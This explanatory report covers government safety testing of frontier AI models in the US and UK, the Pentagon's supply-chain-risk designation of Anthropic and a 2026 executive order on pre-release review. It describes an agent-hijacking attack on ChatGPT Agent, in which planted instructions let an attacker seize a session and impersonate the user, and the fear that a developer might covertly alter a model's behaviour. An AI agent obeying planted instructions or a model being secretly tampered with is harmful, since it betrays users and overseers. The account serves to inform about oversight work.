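Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, added a legal duty for developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, their protection of the model weights and the results of their safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* notes that the results had to cover whether users could trick a model past its safeguards, the kind of weakness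 Amazon later reported in Fable 5. Republicans and the industry saw the duty as overreach, and Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. While the duty lasted, companies had to report their own test results but did not have to give officials a model to test.

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then known, signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would get access to major new models before and after their release and suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Elon Musk's company xAI had also signed an agreement by March 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025). At the time, Musk was leading the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, which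 the institute feared would target it.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. A spokesperson told Axios that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

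The announcement disappeared from the agency's website a few days later. Sources told Gold that the White House had asked for its removal because it would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. Officials also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of interagency meetings. In June they directed it to pause its public reports on models while the administration implemented the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises. The testing continued, but outsiders could see much less of it.

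Britain has published the text of its memoranda. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), says only that cooperation on security "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) goes further, promising UK AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models for three years. Both are voluntary and not legally binding.

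The DeepMind memorandum also provides that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company when it competes for government work. In Nozick's terms, the clause is meant to rule out both a threat and an offer, since a company that stopped sharing its models should be no worse placed to win contracts than one that never started. The guarantee is weak because it is no more binding than the rest of the document. The memorandum also discusses a possible "Gemini for Government" product for British departments, and OpenAI's covers possible data centre projects. A company that hopes for such business may be reluctant to disappoint the department over testing, despite the clause.

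### How a test works

The fullest public account of the procedure is the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written when the institute was about a year old.

Testers cannot test every model, so they first choose which ones to test. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI called itself until February 2025, said that it picks models by the estimated risk that they have harmful capabilities. It bases the estimate on factors such as the computing power used in training and how widely accessible the model will be.

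The testers do as much as they can before they get access to a model, because the launch is often close. They write the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft report with the headline claims they expect to make, and reviewers approve all of it. The institute calls this preregistration, after the scientific practice of committing to a method before seeing the data. Each company and each exercise gets a code name so that people outside the testing team cannot work out who is about to launch what.

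The developer then provides access. The institute asks for the version of the model that the public will use and also a "helpful-only" version, one not trained to refuse harmful requests. When a model refuses a request, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got past its safeguards. The testers also want to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further on particular tasks, and talk to the engineers who know it best. They ask the company not to log their sessions, because logs would expose their methods. American practice is similar. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

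Government staff run the tests themselves. UK AISI described three tiers of testing as its goal:

- Light tests are automated. The model answers question sets and attempts tasks, and another model marks many of the answers against a key that experts have written. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting.
- Standard tests follow if the light ones suggest a jump in a worrying area. Staff devise prompts and attacks by hand and look closely at individual successes and failures, which takes another one to two weeks.
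- Elevated tests are for large jumps or alarming results. Specialists try at length to get dangerous help from the model, and researchers may compare people who use it with people who have only a search engine. This can take several weeks.

If a model needed all three in turn, testing could take well over a month, longer than the 30 days the June order allows for government review. UK AISI has considered saving time by doing most of the work on an earlier "proxy" model, but it does not know how similar the two models would have to be. In the United States, staff from other agencies can join the testing through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes.

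The developer mostly receives a list of problems. In 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities which, in certain conditions, let an attacker take remote control during a session and impersonate the user. The attack combined ordinary software flaws with "agent hijacking", in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Its access included the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for misuse. In response, OpenAI changed its products, its policy enforcement and how it trains its filters.

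The government and the companies both have an interest in presenting these tests as successful, and NIST (2025) referred readers to the companies' own blog posts for the improvements. Still, the flaw was presumably real, since OpenAI fixed it within a day. The case also fits the earlier definition of advice, because the testers reported a problem and attached no penalty to ignoring it.

The developer decides whether to release a model. The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) says it "is not a regulator". It does not guarantee that its feedback is accurate, takes no responsibility for release decisions and does not designate any model as safe. This is partly because testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, so a clean result shows only that they found no danger in the time they had.

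A developer that declines to take part breaks no law and faces no formal penalty in either country. It loses a free examination by people with access to secret information, and the credibility that outside testing gives its safety claims. Nor does anyone have to act on the results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no one in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. In practice, though, refusing is less comfortable for a company in the United States. In July 2026, a month after the Fable 5 order, Axios judged that AI companies "need to keep the government happy".

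### CAISI's money and staff

According to Transformer, CAISI had about $15 million to spend in 2026. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest came from a federal fund for modernising technology, which lent CAISI $10 million over two years. Gold puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30.

Axios cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do what Trump's AI action plan asks of it, so its funding covers about 18 percent of the need. Britain already spends about that much on UK AISI, which makes the estimate seem less extravagant. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI gets between $80 million and $90 million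 a year. It also has more than three times CAISI's staff, although American companies build most frontier models.

The difference may show in system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model. Transformer reports that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may still have found some, because some of its work is classified and a company could not publish those results.

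CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director.

Congress has considered giving CAISI more money. The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules then allowed, and would write its duties into law for the first time. A draft of a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. Transformer argues that money alone would not give CAISI authority. CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decisions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, even though it appears to have tested Fable 5 days before the government took the model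 offline.

### The request about British testers

For several years the American and British institutes worked closely together. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes their joint testing of the model before its release in December 2024. The two governments later promised to advance the partnership as part of a broader technology agreement, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom.

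On September 9, 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI, and that people in Britain feared that only the US government would review frontier AI. Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them, which likely explains Anthropic's decision. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June.

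A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners. The official said the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

The security argument has some force. A model that is very good at finding software flaws could expose weaknesses in American government networks, and officials may want to fix those before anyone else has the model, even an ally. But the British testers were a small group under government security rules, and the leading developers had trusted them with unreleased models for years. The claim about long-standing policy is harder to assess. The 2024 agreements provided for close work with the British institute, and the o1 test was joint. An unwritten rule that American testers go first could have come later, and it would not necessarily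 have kept the British from testing a model before its launch.

The White House did not reply to Politico or Bloomberg beyond the unnamed official's remarks. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported no immediate response from the White House or the two companies. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, and UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

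Anthropic appears to have complied, at least at first. It released the model, Mythos 5.1, only to a set of American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". It declined to comment on the request. The British were therefore excluded as part of a wider restriction, and the public record does not show whether Anthropic would have included them without the request.

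OpenAI also declined to comment, according to Stan, which leaves open whether it complied.

The request named no penalty, so by its wording it was only a request. It looks like more than that because it resembles the export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The White House was asking companies to voluntarily withhold models from British testers, soon after the Commerce Department had compelled Anthropic to withhold its models from all foreign nationals. Complying also carried little risk, because UK AISI could not punish a company for withholding a model. The British agreements were voluntary to protect companies from pressure by the British government, but this also left the institute with no claim to access that it could use to counter American pressure.

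### Reporting to the White House

During the autumn, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on October 12 that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help run the centre six months earlier. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

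On November 8 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics told the AP that politics might shape decisions on matters such as bioweapons, and that the centre's findings might be altered or muted to suit the industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money.

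One reason independence matters here is that it affects how informative a test result is. In an invented example, one model in five has a serious flaw, and an independent tester flags 90 percent of the flawed models and, by mistake, 10 percent of the sound ones. After a clean report, the chance that the model is flawed is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.72), or about 3 percent. If officials who favour the industry suppress half of all the flags, that chance rises to about 13 percent. Bias against a company makes flags less reliable. After a flag from the independent tester, the chance that the model is flawed is about 69 percent. If the tester is under pressure to find fault with a company that the White House dislikes, and flags half of its sound models, the chance falls to 31 percent. A developer in that position has good reason to doubt the finding, and may comply only because of who sent it.

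The other reason is that a tester's position affects how a company interprets the tester's advice. A NIST scientist who tells a developer that its safeguards are weak is giving technical advice, and the developer can argue back. If the scientist answers to the National Cyber Director, whose office has already asked companies to limit one release and withhold models from an ally, the developer may take the same advice as notice of what the White House will want next. It may then postpone its launch without being asked. It may also become more guarded with the testers. Developers give CAISSI versions of their models without safeguards and talk frankly about the models' weak points, which is easier if they expect the results to be used to fix problems rather than to justify a ban. UK AISI makes the related point in *Early lessons* that outside testers have legitimacy because they are independent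 and free of conflicts of interest, including in their choice of which risks to test.

An independent evaluator can also be ignored. CAISI was further from the White House when the government restricted Fable 5, and its findings seem to have had little influence. It was also never fully separate from the officials who impose restrictions, since the bureau that administers export controls belongs to the same department. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer lists such links among the reasons for the institute's influence. But UK AISI cannot block a release or order a company to change a model, and it aims to publish some of its results, which lets companies and outside researchers compare its advice with the evidence. CAISSI had stopped publishing its results by the time its reporting line changed, and in August members of Congress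 had begun asking why.

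## The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on how the Defense Department could use its model, Claude, and risked much more than a developer formally risks by refusing government testing. Three days after a meeting failed to settle the matter, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with it. The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out a long list of mostly undisputed facts.

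### Two exceptions to "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its usage policy let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used the model.

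At first the Pentagon did not seem troubled by the limits. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks on a wider deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two limits.

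Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language from December to early March. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. Both sides also argued in public. On January 9, Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

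On February 24 Amodei met Hegseth. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that his many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, the statute behind Biden's reporting rules, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

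Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump posted an order that every federal agency "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. Just over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and directed his department to designate it a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", although Anthropic was to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

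Anthropic received the formal notice on March 4. That morning Michael, who had just written the memorandum justifying the designation, told Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft that "I think we are very close here," but the two sides did not reach a deal.

### What the designation does

The Pentagon relied on two statutes. Congress passed the first, now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, in 2010. It lets the defense secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military computer systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. Congress was worried that a supplier in a globalised technology industry might slip in counterfeit parts or malicious code. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger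 as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which also allows exclusions from procurement. Its definition of risk is broader because it covers sabotage or other manipulation of a product by "any person", not only an adversary.

A contractor may not build an excluded supplier's product into the systems the designation covers, but it can still use the product elsewhere, for example to run its payroll. The 2010 law does not authorise the secretary to exclude a company from other agencies or to bar contractors from all dealings with it. It also requires him to find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered.

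Hegseth's post went much further than the statutes, so contractors did not know which to follow. Several law firms told clients they might do best to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, work unrelated to defence. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars.

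### The case for each side

The government argued that a buyer can choose its suppliers and terms, and that a software company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. If so, officers might have needed a vendor's permission during an operation. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

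The Pentagon concluded from this that it could not trust Anthropic. Michael warned in his memorandum that the company might disable Claude or change the model's behaviour during fighting if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's lines. Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a vendor of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

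Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court in Washington that the government could simply not buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic objected that the government had also given it a damaging supply-risk label, usually kept for firms from adversary countries, because the company disagreed with the government. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (TPAF, 2026) supported this view, arguing in its brief that the government had imposed unconstitutional conditions outside the contract in question.

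### Hard bargaining or punishment

The Pentagon's threat to stop buying Claude was hard bargaining. Any seller risks losing a customer when it rejects the customer's terms. The threat was not coercive under Wertheimer's test, because Anthropic was not entitled to the Pentagon's business. The demand also concerned the product the Pentagon was buying. It would have been different if Hegseth had threatened to cancel the contract unless Anthropic withdrew a model from public use.

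One way to identify the other kind of threat is to compare its effect with Anthropic's position had it never dealt with the Pentagon. Losing the contract would return Anthropic to that position. The bans on selling to other agencies and to military contractors would leave it worse off, since a company that had never sold to the military could still sell Claude to an aircraft maker's payroll department. The agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. If "multiple billions" meant only $2 billion, the wider measures would have cost Anthropic 20 times that amount, a loss no ordinary customer could impose.

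A threat to use the Defense Production Act is different again, because using the Act would remove the company's option to walk away, which both sides have in ordinary bargaining. Using it against Anthropic would have been closer to an order than to a punishment. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so the courts did not have to decide whether the Act gives the government that power.

This comparison is not enough on its own, because justifiably excluding a real saboteur would also leave it worse off. It also matters whether the government believed the danger was real. Hegseth's ultimatum suggests that he did not, or at least not fully, since he was ready to forgo the label if Anthropic signed, and signing a contract would not make a company that might secretly poison its models any safer. The government's lawyers later said that the risk existed regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights.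 They could reply that signing would have shown that Anthropic accepted the military's authority and was therefore less likely to interfere. But then the label would depend on the company's attitude, which is close to what Anthropic alleged.

The exclusion of Claude from contractors' defence work is harder to classify. A hospital that distrusts a brand of valve can reasonably refuse machines that contain it, even though the valve maker then loses sales to the machines' manufacturers. The Pentagon has a similar interest in what goes into its weapons and networks, so this part of the designation is much easier to defend as a buyer's choice than the ban on all commercial activity.

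Because Anthropic refused, Hegseth's ultimatum was at most a coercive attempt in Lamond's sense.

### The ruling in California

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one for each statute. In San Francisco, it challenged the designation under the 2010 law, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. Judge Lin temporarily blocked all three on March 26. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

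To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking further, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin disagreed, citing *Vullo* among other cases, because Anthropic had been discussing how far the government should be able to use AI, a matter of public concern. She found direct evidence of the motive in the government's statements. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

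The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private, but Lin found that it had not shown this. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which officials praised Claude and raised no supply-chain concern. Michael kept pursuing a deal after the designation. The White House had also discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's new model with advanced hacking skills. Those discussions made little sense if Anthropic was a saboteur.

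Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it governs. Under a line of cases that began with *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), judges weigh a contractor's speech against the government's interest in running its operations well. Lin held that this approach did not apply, because the government uses sovereign rather than contractual power when it bars a company from every agency and from private dealings with contractors. She added that the government would lose even under *Pickering*. Her ruling distinguishes punishment from lawful bargaining and leaves the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic and pick another vendor.

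Lin held that the 2010 law targets covert sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban all commercial activity between contractors and Anthropic. The procedure was also defective. Hegseth announced the decision on a Friday, but Michael's four-page memorandum justifying it is dated the following Monday. Pentagon rules assign that risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The record contains no discussion of less intrusive measures.

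Lin also found that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond first. A response could have corrected the memorandum's mistaken claim that Anthropic could interfere with its models during an operation. Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on military systems, and the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new version before use. The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. This is a more serious concern, because hidden changes to a model can be hard to detect. But Lin noted that the same is true of other companies' models, and that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version.

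Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products. The government had already appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but as of August that appeal was on hold until the court in Washington ruled.

### The ruling in Washington

Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that the 2018 Act sends challenges to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic made similar claims there but had much less success. On April 8 the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an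 active conflict. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on June 3. Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, reported that Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision. The court combined the two petitions.

On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. On the First Amendment, it held that the designation came from Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms, not from its speech (Reason, 2026, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing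 to Agree*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic's conduct fitted the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

The different definitions partly explain why the two rulings conflict. A judge who reads the 2018 Act literally need only find that Anthropic might manipulate its product, not that it is an adversary. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points and argues that Congress's own words show it had different threats in mind.

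The two courts drew opposite conclusions about retaliation from much the same events, and the statutes do not explain why. Amodei's public statement on February 26 was also his refusal of the terms, so the timing does not show whether the designation was a response to the refusal or to his speaking publicly. Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24 had tied the label to the refusal, which supports the Washington court. But the dispute was already in the press by then, and the insults in the February 27 posts and the complaints about publicity in Michael's memorandum are difficult to explain if only the contract mattered. Lin's reading seems stronger for the presidential order and the ban on contractors, which went far beyond any plausible security need. The narrower exclusion that the Washington court reviewed is easier to explain without a retaliatory motive.

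On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises the petition, in which Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also objects that Hegseth cited urgency in a single sentence to skip the notice the Act requires, and that the majority treated this as harmless. As a result, it says, an American company gets less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations, which normally get notice and a chance to respond before a designation.

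Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. As of mid-November, Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing and reported no settlement.

In the meantime the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, but Lin has ruled against the government-wide ban and the wider ban on contractors. The effect is close to that of a private buyer refusing to buy anything that includes Claude, except that Anthropic is still officially labelled a security risk.

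### How other AI companies responded

Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns was partly a bargaining tactic, and at least one competitor's terms may have been less simple than he implied. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater", and said much of their messaging about it was lies. Amodei was not a neutral judge of a rival's deal, but if the agreement did include such a layer, OpenAI had sought some protection of its own in a form the Pentagon could accept.

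Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington in their personal capacities. In California, 38 people working in AI told Lin that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. TechNet (2026), a technology trade association, and three similar groups also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The Washington docket lists only one outside brief for the government as filed, from Thayer.

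These companies could give their support without refusing the Pentagon's terms themselves. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. A supplier with that fear has reason to accept "all lawful uses" and to keep quiet publicly about any doubts it shares with Anthropic. OpenAI's deal therefore does not show whether the company was content with the terms or wanted to avoid what had just happened to Anthropic.

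## The executive order of June 2026 and the calls that delayed it

In the spring of 2026, while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, other officials were deciding what to do about the company's newest model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at breaking into computer systems that Anthropic did not offer it to the public. The company shared it with the government and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, with a few American technology companies and financial institutions whose software underpins much of the internet. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) traces the White House's interest in an order on frontier models to Mythos's arrival.

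The White House was already controlling access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Kahn cites press reports that it had stopped Anthropic, on national security grounds, from giving Mythos to more companies, and calls this an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and by UK AISI. OpenAI's access programme was less restrictive than Anthropic's, yet the government did not examine its expansion as closely. With a written procedure, the government could at least have treated the two similar models alike.

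### How officials drafted the order

Around the end of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director met once with technology and cybersecurity companies and once with trade groups to discuss the security risks of models like Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). White House officials also briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block their release. By the third week of May, officials had briefed the leading companies on the order's contents, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support.

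Officials disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, who directs the president's National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Officials also fought over who would do the testing. The Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead through CAISI, and the intelligence agencies wanted the job too, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading much of the response to Mythos.

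### The cancelled signing

On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign the order in the Oval Office the following afternoon. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

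Published accounts agree that David Sacks, a venture capitalist, helped to stop the order. Sacks had been the White House's AI and crypto czar until late March but still attended that week's official briefings on the order, where he reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. He then called Trump on Thursday morning. An official quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said he did so "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". According to a Politico story that Kahn summarises, Sacks told Trump that voluntary vetting would act as a de facto licensing regime and slow new models, and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory.

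The accounts differ more about Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that both men and Sacks spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. It does not say who placed the calls or what either executive said, and neither company immediately responded to its questions. Kahn describes the calls as part of a lobbying campaign against the order that also reportedly included efforts to get Vice President JD Vance's staff to raise concerns. Semafor gives the staff a larger role. Its sources said the campaign worked because Musk and others could appeal to "accelerationists", people who want AI to advance with as little regulation as possible, in Vance's office and at the National Economic Council. If so, some of the council's staff were resisting even a voluntary review soon after their director had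 proposed something much stricter.

The companies' interests do not fully explain who took which side. The White House had invited Meta and other companies to the signing. Musk's xAI had agreed to government testing of its models two weeks earlier, so he may have objected more to the order's terms than to testing itself. Another official told Axios that the cause "could be CEOs, or egos in general".

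It is also unclear how much the calls mattered. One source told Axios that the order was delayed mainly because Trump "just hates regulation", and that it was "just something doomers wanted". On that account, the callers were telling the president what he already thought. Still, he had been ready to sign on Wednesday, and the timing suggests that the calls at least prompted him to act on a general dislike of regulation. Outsiders can show that the calls took place and that Trump then delayed the order, but they cannot show what he would have done without the calls, which is much the same problem that defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy*.

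Some objections to the draft were unrelated to licensing. A technology industry source asked Axios why the Treasury would take a leading role in finding and fixing software flaws, work that usually falls to NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. The source also said it was unclear whether a company that had given the government a model up to 90 days early could share it with allied countries for their own safety tests. That question arose in practice in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers.

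### What changed before June 2

Trump signed the order in private on June 2, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. The lobbying firm BGR compared the signed text with the May draft and found two notable differences.

The main change was to the length of the government's early access, which fell from up to 90 days to up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. The cut made a large practical difference because companies release models often. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who counted six releases in one recent three-month period. At that rate, the government would have been reviewing about six models at any time if each review took the full 90 days, and about two if each took 30. A shorter window is therefore easier for an understaffed testing office to manage, although it leaves less time for each model.

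The other difference was that the May draft had the agencies consult the director of NIST directly, while the signed order has them consult the secretary of commerce, acting through that director. The NIST director already worked for the secretary, so the change may only have reflected the hierarchy. But the secretary also oversees the bureau that administers export controls, and the change gave the head of a department with power over companies a formal part in designing a voluntary scheme.

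The signed order kept most of the draft, including the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws and the NSA's role in deciding which models the framework covers. Its clause disclaiming any licensing requirement is identical to the one Frazier and Rozenshtein quoted from the leaked draft. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the draft's 90-day testing as mandatory, which is hard to reconcile with that clause. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and formerly Vance's counsel, called the signed order a minor win for the technology industry. He wrote that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over the delay, but "he lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

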